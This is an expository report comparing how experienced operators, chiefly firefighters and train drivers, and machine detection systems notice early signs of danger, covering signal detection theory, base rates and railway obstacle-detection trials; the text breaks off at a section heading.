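# Noticing early signs of danger: experienced operators compared with machines

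## What it means to notice danger early, and how to compare a person with a machine

People who drive trains, keep watch on ships or nurse very ill patients spend much of their working time looking out for trouble that does not come. They work alongside instruments, such as monitors that sound when a heart rate leaves its permitted range and radar that plots the courses of other ships. Experienced operators sometimes notice an early cue and react before the instruments do. An early cue is a faint or ambiguous sign that appears before the danger is obvious or any reading crosses an alarm limit. Designers of automation have to decide whether sensors and software can take over the task of noticing these cues. The evidence comes partly from psychologists who study expertise and partly from engineers who build detectors, and the two groups measure success differently.

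*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988), a study for the US Army, records a typical case from a house fire in the United States. An officer led his crew inside and had them direct water at what looked like the seat of the fire, at the back of the house. The water did not have the effect he expected, so he backed off and tried again. He then noticed that the house was getting intensely hot and very quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed within a minute of their leaving. The real fire was in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense", but the researchers' explanation is that the heat, the noise and the effect of the water did not fit together as they did in the fires he knew.

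### Recognising a situation, and failing to recognise one

The usual terms for what the officer was doing come from Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how people control complex systems. Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. Müller and Schmidt (2024), in *Beyond object identification*, show why the second and third levels matter with the example of a train entering a station. Software may classify the shapes on the platform as people with near certainty, but this reveals almost nothing about danger, because people normally stand on platforms. The driver needs to know what those people are doing and whether one of them is about to come too close. A train takes so long to stop that the driver usually cannot wait to see whether this happens.

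Going through all three levels in a few seconds leaves little time to weigh options. To find out what fire officers do instead, the psychologist Klein and his co-authors interviewed 26 of them, with an average of 23 years' service, about 32 difficult incidents. They identified 156 decision points in the accounts, moments when the officer could have acted differently. At 127 of these, the officer recognised a familiar kind of situation and did what it typically calls for. Officers compared two or more options in fewer than 12% of cases. By their own estimates, they made about 78% of the decisions in under a minute.

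Klein calls this recognition-primed decision making. The person recognizes the situation as a familiar type, and so knows what to expect, which cues to watch and one plausible action to take. The person imagines taking that action and goes ahead if it seems to work. If it has a flaw, the person adjusts it, or drops it and considers the next one that comes to mind. The expectations matter most for early warning because a developing danger violates them. At three of the 156 decision points, including the house fire, the officer acted because the situation did not match the officer's expectations.

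This is weaker evidence of skill than it sounds. Klein and colleagues studied how officers decide, not how often they decide well, and they found errors of judgement in some incidents. The officers described the incidents from memory, in a few cases more than five years later. The interviewers often had to infer what the alternatives had been, and nobody formally checked whether two coders would classify the same decision the same way.

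In *Problem detection*, Klein, Pliske and colleagues (2004) argue that noticing a problem largely consists in doubting one's current account of what is going on. They drew on a collection of more than 1,000 incidents from firefighting, nursing, weather forecasting, naval command and other work. They concluded that an older model, in which small discrepancies add up until they pass a threshold and the person notices a problem, fails in the hard cases. A reading counts as a discrepancy only for someone who already knows what it should have been. People also explain small oddities away, and the researchers suspect that each explanation commits them further to the mistaken account, until they abandon it all at once.

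Sometimes an operator has to notice that something is missing. During the 1991 Gulf War, a US naval commander received a report that Iraq had fired an Exocet missile in his general direction. He readied his crew, then noticed that no other ship in the area was sending messages about a missile. He judged that the report was probably wrong, and it was. Sensors do not directly detect a missing message, so software could use the silence only if it had a model, programmed or learned, of which messages should arrive. Klein, Pliske and colleagues present their account as a set of hypotheses. They did not count how often each kind of incident occurred, so their account does not show how many oddities experienced people miss.

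### When experience deserves trust

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein documented its successes. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) found that they disagreed less than they had expected. They agree that skilled intuition occurs when a cue in the situation calls up something stored in memory, which supplies the answer. Such intuition therefore requires an environment regular enough to contain valid cues, and a person who has had the chance to learn them through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

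An environment can be regular without being certain. Poker is regular because good play reliably improves the odds. Firefighting and medicine are fairly regular, and picking individual stocks is hardly regular at all. Feedback can also be plentiful and wrong. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue and did not wash his hands between patients, so his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease.

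The two conditions need checking even when a person is confident in their judgment, because confidence reflects how consistent the available information is, and flimsy, repetitive information can be very consistent. Skill also varies between tasks within one profession. Auditors, for example, may be good with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

Rare disasters fit these conditions badly. A driver may work an entire career without meeting a particular kind of collision, and so gets almost no practice with it. Feedback is also poor, because a precaution that works removes the evidence that it was needed. If a crew leaves a house and the floor holds, nobody finds out how close it came to falling. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper where the heat shielding on the structural supports had been unexpectedly damaged. The firefighters had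 experience with fires but had never had a chance to learn how that building would behave in one.

This counts more against the claim that veterans recognise disasters than against the claim that they recognise departures from normal. The officer in the burning house had learned, many times over, how ordinary house fires respond to water, but not what a basement fire feels like from the floor above. Kahneman and Klein draw a related distinction when they describe spotting anomalies as part of real expertise. Spotting an anomaly means comparing the outside world with familiar patterns, which people can do well, whereas they are bad at telling their own sound intuitions from unsound ones. Years of uneventful work may well train someone to notice that something is abnormal without training them to identify the problem, but a great many abnormalities turn out to be harmless.

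Machines depend on regularity too. Kahneman and Klein's requirements for building a decision algorithm include a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases and a low chance that changing conditions will make the algorithm obsolete. Rare disasters give software few similar cases to learn from, just as they do people. Where the requirements hold, algorithms have a strong record. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by Grove and colleagues of 136 studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared statistical prediction with human judgement. The algorithm was more accurate in 63 studies, people were more accurate in 8, and there was no difference in 65. Kahneman and Klein expect machines to clearly outperform people where cues are so weak that only perfectly consistent use of them helps, and where the environment is so predictable that the only errors people still make are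 lapses of attention. Much of the work of a lookout or a ward nurse probably falls between the two.

### Scoring a detector

The house-fire story records a success but leaves out the houses that felt wrong but did not collapse. Signal detection theory, which radar engineers and psychologists of perception developed in the 1950s, requires counting both correct alarms and false ones. It treats a person or a machine as a detector that takes some amount of evidence of danger from each scene and raises the alarm when that amount passes a threshold. Harmless scenes also produce some evidence, and because their range overlaps with that of dangerous scenes, any threshold will lead to mistakes.

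The hit rate, H, is the share of real dangers that the detector flags; medical papers call it sensitivity. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless situations that it flags as dangerous. Neither means much alone, since a detector that sounds all the time has a hit rate of 100%. The theory combines them into two other quantities:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.80) is about 0.84. Discriminability, d′ (read "d-prime"), measures how far apart the average dangerous and harmless scenes are in the evidence the detector receives. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the detector requires before it raises the alarm. It is positive if the detector tends not to raise the alarm and negative if it tends to raise it. Both formulas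 assume that the evidence follows a normal curve with the same spread for dangerous and harmless scenes, which is only approximately true of real data.

Suppose that a person and a machine watch the same scenes, with these results:

| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.842 | −1.645 | 2.49 | +0.40 |
| Machine | 0.95 | 0.20 | 1.645 | −0.842 | 2.49 | −0.40 |

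The person and the machine are equally good at telling danger from harmlessness. The machine catches 95% of dangers and the person 80% because the machine sounds the alarm on less evidence. Comparing only these hit rates would wrongly suggest that the machine sees better. Under the model, if the person reported every slight doubt, their results would match the machine's.

The choice of criterion still matters. If one scene in 100 is dangerous, then over 10,000 scenes the person catches 80 of the 100 dangers and raises 495 false alarms, while the machine catches 95 and raises 1,980. The machine therefore raises 99 more false alarms for each additional danger it catches. That may be well worth it when a false alarm means a nurse takes a second look at a patient, but it is not when an express train has to make an emergency stop.

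### What rarity does to an alarm

Serious danger is usually much rarer than one scene in 100. The frequency of danger among all the situations watched is the base rate, and it largely decides the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that turn out to be real. With base rate b,

positive predictive value = Hb / [Hb + F(1 − b)]

A very good detector might flag 99% of dangerous scenes and only 1% of harmless ones (a d′ of about 4.65). If one scene in 10,000 is dangerous, a million scenes include 100 dangerous ones, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless scenes, so only about 1% of its 10,098 alarms are real. To make even half the alarms real, the designers would have to cut the false alarm rate a hundredfold, to about one in 10,000.

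The same arithmetic applies to people, though they can look again before they report anything. It also distorts tests, because researchers who want results within a reasonable time fill their test sets with hazards. If half the scenes in a test are dangerous, 99% of this detector's alarms are real, compared with 1% on the job. Volunteers who know that hazards are coming also have every reason to report danger on weaker evidence. Klein, Pliske and colleagues point out that a high false alarm rate makes it easy for the people who have to respond to dismiss the signs of a real upset.

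When watching is continuous, somebody has to decide what counts as one scene. A camera system that judges one image per second and wrongly flags 1% of harmless images raises 36 false alarms an hour. For such systems, the number of false alarms per hour or per kilometre is more informative than a percentage.

Many machines give a score instead of a yes or no and let the user set the alarm threshold. Plotting hit rate against false alarm rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax gives a curve called the receiver operating characteristic. The area under that curve (AUROC) equals the probability that the detector ranks a random dangerous case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It does not depend on any one threshold. Under the normal-curve model, the person and the machine in the table both have an AUROC of about 0.96.

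A detector with an excellent AUROC can be close to useless for rare dangers. At a false alarm rate of one in 10,000, the person or the machine in the worked example would catch only about 11% of dangers, and with a base rate of one in 10,000, roughly nine alarms in ten would still be false. A machine's AUROC also can't be compared directly with a person's hit rate, because a person who answers yes or no supplies a single point, while the machine supplies a curve. It is better to set the machine to the person's false alarm rate and then compare their hit rates, which are both 80% in the worked example.

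None of these measures includes time. Lead time is the interval between the first warning and the moment when action is too late. In the house fire, it ran from the officer's first unease to the last moment the crew could still have reached the door. If braking can no longer help in the last half minute before a collision, measuring lead time back from the collision overstates it by half a minute. Evidence of a developing danger tends to build up gradually, so a detector with a laxer criterion warns sooner but raises more false alarms. A claim that one detector warns earlier than another should therefore include the false alarm rates of both.

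### What makes a comparison fair

Even correct scores can mislead about why a person and a machine scored differently. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does when tested. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. They have the knowledge but lack the motor control to show it.

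Firestone recommends three ways of removing such obstacles when comparing people with machines. The first is to limit the machine as people are limited. Researchers had emphasized that changes to an image too small for people to notice could make software mistake a cat for a dog. When Elsayed and colleagues required the changes to survive a simulated human retina, the altered cats began to look like dogs to people too, at least in brief glimpses. The second is to limit people as the machine is limited. Image classifiers had labelled certain meaningless patterns as familiar objects, including a crossword puzzle, which seemed bizarre. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the same fixed labels, people tended to agree with the software more often than chance would predict. The third is to give each side a version of the task that suits it, much as psychologists reward children with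 stickers and adults with money.

Kim and colleagues (2018) tested nine image-recognition networks on judging whether two simple shapes were the same or different. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not reliably above chance after a million. Firestone treats this gap as a real difference in competence between people and networks of that design, because neither eyesight nor a restricted set of answers could explain it.

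Firestone asks whether machines process the world as people do, and he separates this question from the engineering task of building machines that work. A safety engineer has to care about performance, because passengers don't benefit from a competence that fails to show itself. If a lookout's eyes tire after three hours, the engineer has to count that in judging the lookout. Competence also matters to the engineer because it indicates what a repair would achieve. A better camera would help a machine that misses a pedestrian because its camera is poor, but not one that sees the pedestrian clearly and cannot tell waiting from stepping out.

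A fair comparison of operators and machines gives both the same information, the same time and the same definition of success. All three conditions are easy to violate. A train driver who judges photographs lacks motion, sound and knowledge of the route, and a detection system that runs on ordinary video lacks the infrared and laser sensors it might carry in service. Giving both the same inputs shows which makes better use of the evidence. A railway deciding what to install may reasonably prefer to let each use everything it has, as long as nobody presents the result as a comparison of judgement alone. Time also has to match, because a person can study a still image for a minute, while a driver at speed has to judge a changing scene much faster.

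The definition of success is the hardest thing to make equal for a person and a machine. Software that correctly labels every person on Müller and Schmidt's platform has succeeded by one standard, but it may not have started the driver's task. The comparison also depends on who supplies the right answers. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by the judgement of their peers, while those in Kahneman's compare experts with the best available statistical model. Kahneman and Klein note that the same clinicians can beat novices and lose to the model. If a panel of experts decides which scenes were dangerous, no machine can outscore the panel. An outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as a collision or a positive blood culture, is a better standard, although timely action may prevent it.

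Critics tend to examine the machine's score closely but accept the human's without checking it. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, warns of "anthropofabulation", the habit of scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of what humans can do. Measuring how actual lookouts and nurses perform on ordinary shifts, including the dangers they miss, would correct this.

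### Three tasks that "noticing" covers

The word "noticing" covers three tasks, and people and machines may have quite different strengths in each. One is sensing a faint signal, such as a small shape far down the track or a slight change of skin colour. Better optics and steadier attention help with this, and d′ is a good measure of performance. Another is interpreting the signal, which means knowing what it implies. A trainee nurse can correctly record a premature baby's falling temperature and turn up the incubator without recognising the infection that is causing it. Endsley's levels of understanding and projection are part of interpretation.

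Recognising that something fits no pattern is another separate ability, and the fire officer did this even though he failed to interpret what he sensed. It matters most in an open environment, a setting such as a road, a railway line or the sea, where nobody can list in advance all the objects, people and events that might appear. There the operator will sooner or later meet an unfamiliar hazard, a danger that fits no category the machine was trained on and no pattern the person was taught. A classifier with a fixed set of labels has to give the hazard one of those labels, or a low score on all of them, unless its designers have added a "none of these" option. A vision-language model, an AI model that takes images or video together with text and answers in text, is not limited to fixed labels, but it may still fail to report that something is unfamiliar when it should.

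This last task is also the hardest to score. Measuring the hit rate requires a set of unfamiliar hazards, and these have to stay hidden from both developers and instructors. Once developers train a machine on them or instructors teach them to operators, they are no longer unfamiliar. Measuring the false alarm rate requires long stretches of ordinary operation, including the odd but harmless events that occur in them.

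## Trains: how far ahead drivers and detection systems see an obstacle

Sensing a faint signal is the part of noticing danger that researchers can measure most directly. On a railway, they measure how far ahead a driver or detection system can see an obstacle. A train cannot steer around an obstacle and needs hundreds of metres to stop from ordinary main-line speeds, so the driver or system has to pick out a person, a car or a fallen tree while it still takes up a tiny part of the view ahead.

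Metros largely avoid this problem because they mostly run in tunnels or on viaducts that keep people away from the rails. Hyde, Ulianov and colleagues (2021) note in *Use cases for obstacle detection and track intrusion detection systems* that metros therefore need equipment to detect intruders only at station platforms. On a main line, trespassers, large animals, road vehicles and falling rocks can all reach the rails. Tagiew of the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research argues in *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) that railways could not justify the cost of fencing everything off. Moving trains striking people accounted for 64.5% of deaths in railway accidents in the European Union in 2021, and level-crossing accidents for another 34.3%.

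Railway engineers describe how much of the driver's work a system takes over by its grade of automation (GoA):

| Grade | Who starts and stops the train | Who watches the track | Who deals with disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoA1 | Driver, with automatic protection as a backstop | Driver | Driver |
| GoA2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| GoA3 | System | System | Attendant on board |
| GoA4 | System | System | System, with no staff on board |

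At GoA2 the driver has less to do but must stay alert. GoA3 removes the person who watches the track, so a railway that adopts it on an open line has to show that something else can monitor the track at least as well.

### The driver as a legal yardstick

EU Regulation 402/2013 gives developers three ways to show that the risks of a new railway system are acceptable: following codes of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in service, or estimating the risk explicitly. Tagiew noted in 2023 that no standards yet covered obstacle detection. A developer who estimates the risk explicitly has to show that the chance of an accident with one death is below one in ten million per hour, and that the chance of an accident with several deaths is below one in a billion per hour. This requires data on routes, timetables, braking and how often obstacles appear.

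Comparison with an existing system needs less data. The existing system must be a "reference system", which the regulation defines as one "proven in use to have an acceptable safety level". It must still qualify for approval today, have similar functions and interfaces to the new system, and work in similar operational and environmental conditions. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, argue that a human driver meets this definition. Because the regulation requires only similar functions, the replacement would need just the functions on an agreed list, such as detecting objects and deciding which are obstacles, rather than every mental ability a driver has.

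The word "similar" also affects the choice of sensors. Tagiew and Balaji report a consensus that ordinary colour cameras are similar enough to the human eye to compare the two directly. A system with different inputs would have to reach the same level of safety in another way, and they think regulators would still need figures for human performance. Both work at a research centre within Germany's Federal Railway Authority, but they present this as their own reading of the law, not the authority's.

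If regulators accept the argument, the target for a machine becomes a driver's measured performance, including the driver's failures. Railways with human drivers are acceptably safe partly because signals keep trains apart and barriers keep most cars off crossings, so a driver can be a valid reference system and still detect many obstacles too late.

### Drivers in the simulator

Few measurements existed, so the German centre funded the ATO-Sense project. Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested 43 qualified drivers in two simulators, 18 in one (with an average of 7.3 years of experience) and 25 in the other (9.9 years). Coloured cubes appeared on or beside straight, nearly level track about 800 m ahead, and the drivers sounded the horn as soon as they noticed one. The cubes were 90 cm or 180 cm high, roughly the heights of a child and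 an adult. Some were the orange of a safety vest, and others were a brownish orange with about half the contrast against the background. The train travelled at 40, 100 or 160 km/h.

Tagiew and Balaji published the resulting 711 measurements as an open dataset. Cogan, Bosch and colleagues (2025) analysed 690 of them in *Evaluating train drivers' performance to inform the development of automatic train operation*. Average reaction times ranged from 1.1 seconds in the easiest condition to 15.7 seconds in the hardest. Apparent size had the largest effect, with drivers taking more than four times as long to react to the cubes that looked smallest on the screen as to those that looked largest. Low contrast increased reaction times by 25%. Compared with reactions at 100 km/h, those at 40 km/h took 136% longer and those at 160 km/h took 29% less time.

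With the smallest-looking orange cube, drivers reacted sooner at higher speed but were closer to the cube when they did. At 40 km/h they took 10.8 seconds to sound the horn, in which time the train covers about 120 m, leaving about 680 m to the cube. At 160 km/h they took 4.6 seconds, in which time the train covers about 204 m, leaving about 596 m. Drivers reacted sooner at the higher speed partly because an object grows faster in the view of a faster train.

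The equipment also partly explains some of the quickest reactions. To the naked eye, a 180 cm cube 800 m away spans about 7.7 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree). The Berlin screen showed it at 7.6 arcminutes, but the DLR projector showed it at 13.4, the size it would appear from about 460 m. Every average reaction time below two seconds came from these enlarged cubes.

Cogan and colleagues acknowledge that the task was easier than real driving. The drivers knew that cubes would appear, and met several on each run of about half an hour, much shorter than a seven-hour shift. No curves or vegetation hid the cubes. The drivers did not have to decide whether a cube was dangerous, and they did not brake. However, they did not know the routes, and a driver on a familiar line knows where to look.

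The most serious gap for a safety benchmark is that the project team did not publish how many cubes drivers missed. If every driver met every planned cube, there were 756 cubes, and 45 have no recorded reaction. Drivers would then have missed at most about 6%, and technical failures probably explain some of those 45. But a horn sounded at the last moment also counts as a reaction, and neither paper gives a false alarm rate. The data therefore show how quickly drivers reacted when they did react, but they can't be used to calculate d′.

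### Drivers on real track

Outdoor tests produce much shorter distances for people and cars. Tagiew and Balaji collected the published results, and the table gives the median distances from two sets of German field experiments:

| Object | By day | At night |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangle of 2 m², 30% contrast | over 750 m | 180 m |
| Rectangle of 0.4 m², 30% contrast | over 750 m | 60 m |
| Rectangle of 2 m², 8% contrast | 500 m | under 60 m |
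| Rectangle of 0.4 m², 8% contrast | 240 m | under 60 m |
| Person in a safety jacket | 400 m | under 60 m |
| Passenger car | 300 m | under 60 m |
| Person in ordinary clothes | 240 m | under 60 m |

A small, high-contrast object is visible from farther away than a large one that blends in. This probably explains much of the difference from the simulator, where even the duller cubes were a solid orange-brown. Darkness removes most of the advantage of a safety jacket.

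These are medians, so half of the detections came later. In Russian field tests, the average detection distance was 323 m for an adult-sized target, with individual results from 147 m to 600 m, and only 186 m for a child-sized target. Japanese accident records give median distances of 60 m for fallen trees and 30 m for fallen rocks. Those records probably understate how far ahead drivers usually see obstacles, because they leave out drivers who saw one early enough to stop.

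Stopping distance grows with the square of speed. If a train brakes at a steady rate a from speed v, it needs

distance = v² / 2a

A train braking at 0.7 m/s² needs about 1,400 m to stop from 160 km/h and about 90 m from 40 km/h, excluding reaction time. A typical driver sees a person at 240 m by day, which is enough distance to stop from about 66 km/h, and at 60 m by night, which is enough from about 33 km/h. A driver at 160 km/h who brakes the instant a person comes into view at 240 m still hits them at about 146 km/h, only a quarter of a second later than without braking.

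Accident data show a similar pattern. Tagiew and Balaji cite an analysis of accidents in an undisclosed European region between January 2022 and January 2024, which found that drivers could avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%) and about 12% in all conditions. Accident statistics also leave out many near misses, as Cogan and colleagues point out, and in some of these the driver prevented a collision.

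Seeing an obstacle early helps even when the train cannot stop in time, because the driver can sound the horn and give people time to get away. Tagiew considers a train that is travelling at 130 km/h towards a stranded car and can brake at 1 m/s². The train needs 652 m to stop. If the driver sees the car at 300 m, the daytime median, the person in the car has 9.6 seconds between hearing the horn and the impact, according to Tagiew's formula. If the driver sees it at 60 m, the person has 1.7 seconds. A detector that doubled the driver's range at night could therefore save lives even if it didn't prevent many collisions.

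### How a detection system works

Designers combine several kinds of sensor because each fails in different conditions. Colour cameras supply the detail that software needs to tell a person from a signal post, but like the driver's eyes they need light. Two cameras side by side also measure distance, because a near object shifts more between the two images than a far one. Infrared cameras detect heat, so they work in the dark. Radar sends out radio waves and measures an object's distance and speed from the echo. Lidar does much the same with laser light and measures distance very precisely, but few of its beams hit a distant object.

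Combining these outputs is called sensor fusion. *Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, tested on a Dutch passenger train. A neural network, software that has learned from labelled images, draws a box around each object it recognises in the camera picture. A tracking program follows the boxes from one picture to the next, filtering out momentary detections and bridging short gaps. Other software then uses either the paired cameras or the lidar points inside the box to work out how far away each object is, and compares the object's position with the train's predicted path. The train stops for an object on the track or within half a metre of it, and slows down for one within a metre and a half.

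This network could label only people, trains, buffer stops and road vehicles. A fallen tree fits none of these categories, so the system could easily fail to report it. In tests with the train standing still, the engineers also tried grouping lidar points into solid shapes without identifying what each shape was. They thought this showed promise, but did not use it on the moving train.

When a detection system brakes unnecessarily, the stop delays the trains behind and can damage the vehicle. Tagiew points out that on many trains nobody can release the emergency brake until the train has stopped completely. Because obstacles are so rare, false alarms have to be far rarer than misses. Tagiew therefore proposes judging a system by the distance at which it has detected a given share of obstacles and by its false alarms per hour. Published trials usually report the distance without the false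 alarm rate.

### What the trials have found

Braakman and colleagues ran their GoA4 train between Hengelo and Enschede from June to September 2025, as part of Europe's Rail, the EU's railway research programme. It carried no passengers and always had a safety driver on board. It made 49 automatic runs, covering about 392 km in 9 hours 45 minutes, all in daylight and mostly in dry weather.

With the train standing still, the paired cameras consistently detected a person at up to 50 m and another train or a buffer stop at up to 70 m. A second sensor unit, which combined lidar with a camera with a longer lens, detected a person at up to 70 m and a train or buffer stop at up to 90 m. The network could recognise obstacles beyond 90 m in this unit's pictures, but too few lidar points reached them for the software to determine whether they were on the track. The engineers used only the paired cameras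 when the train was moving, because the lidar unit had reliability problems and they wanted a simple, stable system. The automatic runs therefore did not test sensor fusion.

The engineers tested the moving train against obstacles only at about 20 km/h, in good weather and on yard track. The obstacle was a mannequin in a reflective vest, which is easier to see than a trespasser in dark clothes. Early software faults forced the safety driver to step in. After the engineers fixed these faults, the system missed no obstacles and stopped the train at least 15 m short of them. They made at least ten runs with the mannequin, which is too few to establish a hit rate, because a system that missed one mannequin in ten would still have a 35% chance of ten faultless runs. On a separate set of 600 images, the network missed some obstacles, mostly those that were far away or in crowds.

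People standing safely behind the line on a platform set off false alarms, as did trains on neighbouring tracks in curves. Braakman and colleagues describe these as mostly cautious errors but give no hourly rate, and the trial was too short to measure a useful one. Even if the train had never braked without cause in 9 hours 45 minutes, the true rate could plausibly be one false stop every three or four hours, which would be intolerable on a busy line.

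Braakman and colleagues calculate that the system could protect the train at up to 34 km/h, assuming a delay of one second and full braking at 1.1 m/s². At that speed the train needs 50 m to stop, which is as far away as the cameras can detect a person. Keeping the 15 m safety gap would reduce the maximum speed to about 28 km/h. That is fast enough for the yard, where the limit is 20 km/h, but the line between the two towns allows 125 km/h.

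Other recent demonstrations have yielded less data. In *The Latest Advancements in Fully Automated Train Operation Incorporating EU-RAIL Results*, Gurnik, Matowicki and colleagues (2026) set out a test plan for a converted railcar on a Czech regional line with several unprotected level crossings. The scenarios include road vehicles on the crossings and animals near the track, which approximate an open environment better than a mannequin in a yard does, but the paper contains no detection results. Italy's state railway group tested obstacle detection with supervised braking at Bologna, but FS News' *FS digital automated train trials at San Donato* gives no detection ranges.

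The longest published ranges come from an older Dutch trial. Between 2020 and 2022, the infrastructure manager ProRail, the freight operator Lineas and the manufacturer Alstom fitted a shunting locomotive with radar and several cameras and drove it at up to 30 km/h in a yard at Oosterhout. According to ProRail's *Automatic Shunting* (2023), the system detected people and cars at around 300 m and wagons at around 450 m. It had to be somewhat closer to identify a person or a wagon, about 250 m for a person. With radar and cameras combined, the distance error was below 1%. The ranges at Hengelo were shorter, at 50 m to 90 m, because that later project aimed to test the whole chain of automatic operation and kept its sensing simple, while the Oosterhout locomotive had radar and cameras built for long range.

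Thick fog covered the yard at the final demonstration, but the system detected objects that the people present could not see, at about the same distances as in clear weather. Low sun and overhanging grass caused trouble, and the team did not test detection in curves. The team observed very few false alarms and no misses of the kinds of object the system had learned, but ProRail did not collect enough data to work out error rates for obstacles. The claims in the trial report are more modest than those of the manufacturer, Alstom (2022), which had announced that the system could detect obstacles up to 1,000 m away in all weather.

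The locomotive did worse at a routine part of a shunting driver's job. Where tracks divide, an experienced driver can check which way the train will go by looking at the moving blades of the points from more than 100 m away. The system could not read the blades reliably and used indicator flags beside the track instead. With the flags, it identified the setting in 95% of cases at 120 m to 150 m, and in 99% at 50 m to 70 m. ProRail concluded that the system was not ready to run without a driver in a yard with no signals.

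### Where the machine matches the driver

On a clear day, a good detection system sees a person about as far away as a driver does. The Oosterhout system detects a person at 300 m, while the median for drivers is 240 m, or 400 m if the person is wearing a safety jacket. The match is only approximate, because the teams used different targets and the machine was moving at no more than 30 km/h. The driver's figure is a median, whereas ProRail gives a typical value without its spread. In fog, radar has a clear advantage, though the evidence comes from one day. Lidar measured distances to within 1 m at up to 100 m, and a person judging by eye is unlikely to be as accurate.

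A machine could improve most on a driver at night, when the driver typically sees a person at less than 60 m. Infrared and radar do not need daylight, so a large gain is likely. The Oosterhout team made some recordings at night but did not publish separate ranges for them, and Braakman and colleagues left night-time detection out of their trial. Nobody in these trials measured detection at high speed. A train travelling at 160 km/h needs about 1,400 m to stop, several times the range of either Dutch system. Hyde and colleagues describe SMART2, a European project with a target range of 2,000 m. Neither a driver nor a sensor on the train can see round a curve, so the project planned to add sensors beside the track and in the air, which could allow a railway to detect obstacles that are out of the driver's sight.

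Attention is harder to compare. A camera does not tire, and the drivers in ATO-Sense were rested and expecting cubes. Their results therefore don't show how often a driver hours into an uneventful shift would miss an unexpected obstacle. The trials also don't show how well the detection systems handle objects outside their training set. ProRail notes that its system would need further training to detect and react to other specific objects.

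*Release of the Open Data Set* (Europe's Rail, 2026) describes a shortage of open, standardised railway data that includes rare, safety-critical events, and presents a new dataset to help reduce it. With shared recordings, engineers could compare detectors on the same scenes, and researchers could also show those scenes to drivers.

Engineers in Germany have installed obstacle detection on a suburban train, where it can run in the background during test journeys, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Vehicle Conversion AutomatedTrain* (2026). This lets them count how often the system would have stopped the train unnecessarily.

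## Trains: reading people's intentions and sensing faults

Train drivers have to predict what people near the track will do from how they look, where they are and what they are doing, because detecting people does not show which of them are in danger. On a station platform, a system that only detects people cannot distinguish the rare person about to step off the edge from everyone waiting for a train, and a train that braked for all of them could not run a service.

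When Helsinki was planning to run its metro without drivers, Karvonen, Aaltonen and colleagues (2011) found in *Hidden roles of the train driver* that metro drivers did much more than move the train and work its doors. They watched and interpreted events around the train, and kept a closer eye on children, on passengers with skateboards or wheelchairs and on anyone who seemed drunk or threatening. *Unraveling Metro Train Driver's Work*, an earlier paper on the same subject, drew on interviews and observation of drivers at work. Müller and Schmidt point out, however, that Karvonen and colleagues gave these judgements only as examples and did not investigate how drivers make them.

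### What drivers look for in a scene

Müller and Schmidt interviewed 33 train drivers with between 1 and 45 years of experience (19.6 on average). Each driver saw 15 still images taken from the train's perspective, including a busy platform, a level crossing, track workers and a fallen tree. The drivers answered five questions about each image: how dangerous the situation was, why, what would make it less dangerous, what would make it more dangerous and how ambiguous it was. The researchers chose still images because drivers watching a video would have seen how people were moving and might not have thought to mention it.

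In the interviews, the drivers made 11,741 statements about risk, an average of 23.7 per driver and image. About 40% concerned people and 18.5% objects and animals. Most of the rest concerned the setting, such as the train's speed, the type of line, the light and the fences.

Of all the drivers' statements, 9.6% were about who a person was, and 7.1% were about mental states, such as what the person might know, intend or be able to hear. Location accounted for 6.9%, movement for 5.9%, actions for 5.2% and physical features such as clothing and posture for 4.9%. Actions here are behaviour with a purpose, such as waiting for a train, while movement is only walking or standing still. With objects and animals, drivers mainly wanted to know what the thing was. Identity made up 42% of these statements, compared with 24% of statements about people.

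Drivers considered different mental states depending on whom they saw. With track workers, they thought about knowledge, such as whether a worker knew how the points were set, and hardly ever about emotions or intentions. With ordinary people, they thought about emotions and intentions and hardly ever about knowledge. They thought most about perception when they saw a child in a hood walking beside the track, facing away from the train, or a person walking between the rails.

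One image showed a pram on the track with nobody near it. It prompted more statements about people's intentions than any other image, and drivers rated it 8.0 out of 10 for danger, almost as high as the fallen tree (8.1). "Where there's a pram, there's a mother," one driver explained, and he expected her to come faster and be more distraught as his locomotive approached. He had inferred from the pram a person he could not see, her state of mind, and her movement onto the track. The detection system on the Dutch train at Hengelo had no label for a pram. Adding one would help the system avoid the pram, but would not enable it to predict that a mother might run onto the track.

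Knowledge of the route can change how a driver interprets a cue. Shown an image of a person standing alone at the end of a platform, one driver said he would normally know whether a passenger train was due. If one was, the person was probably a passenger. If not, he would be more inclined to suspect that the person intended suicide.

### Whether the drivers are right

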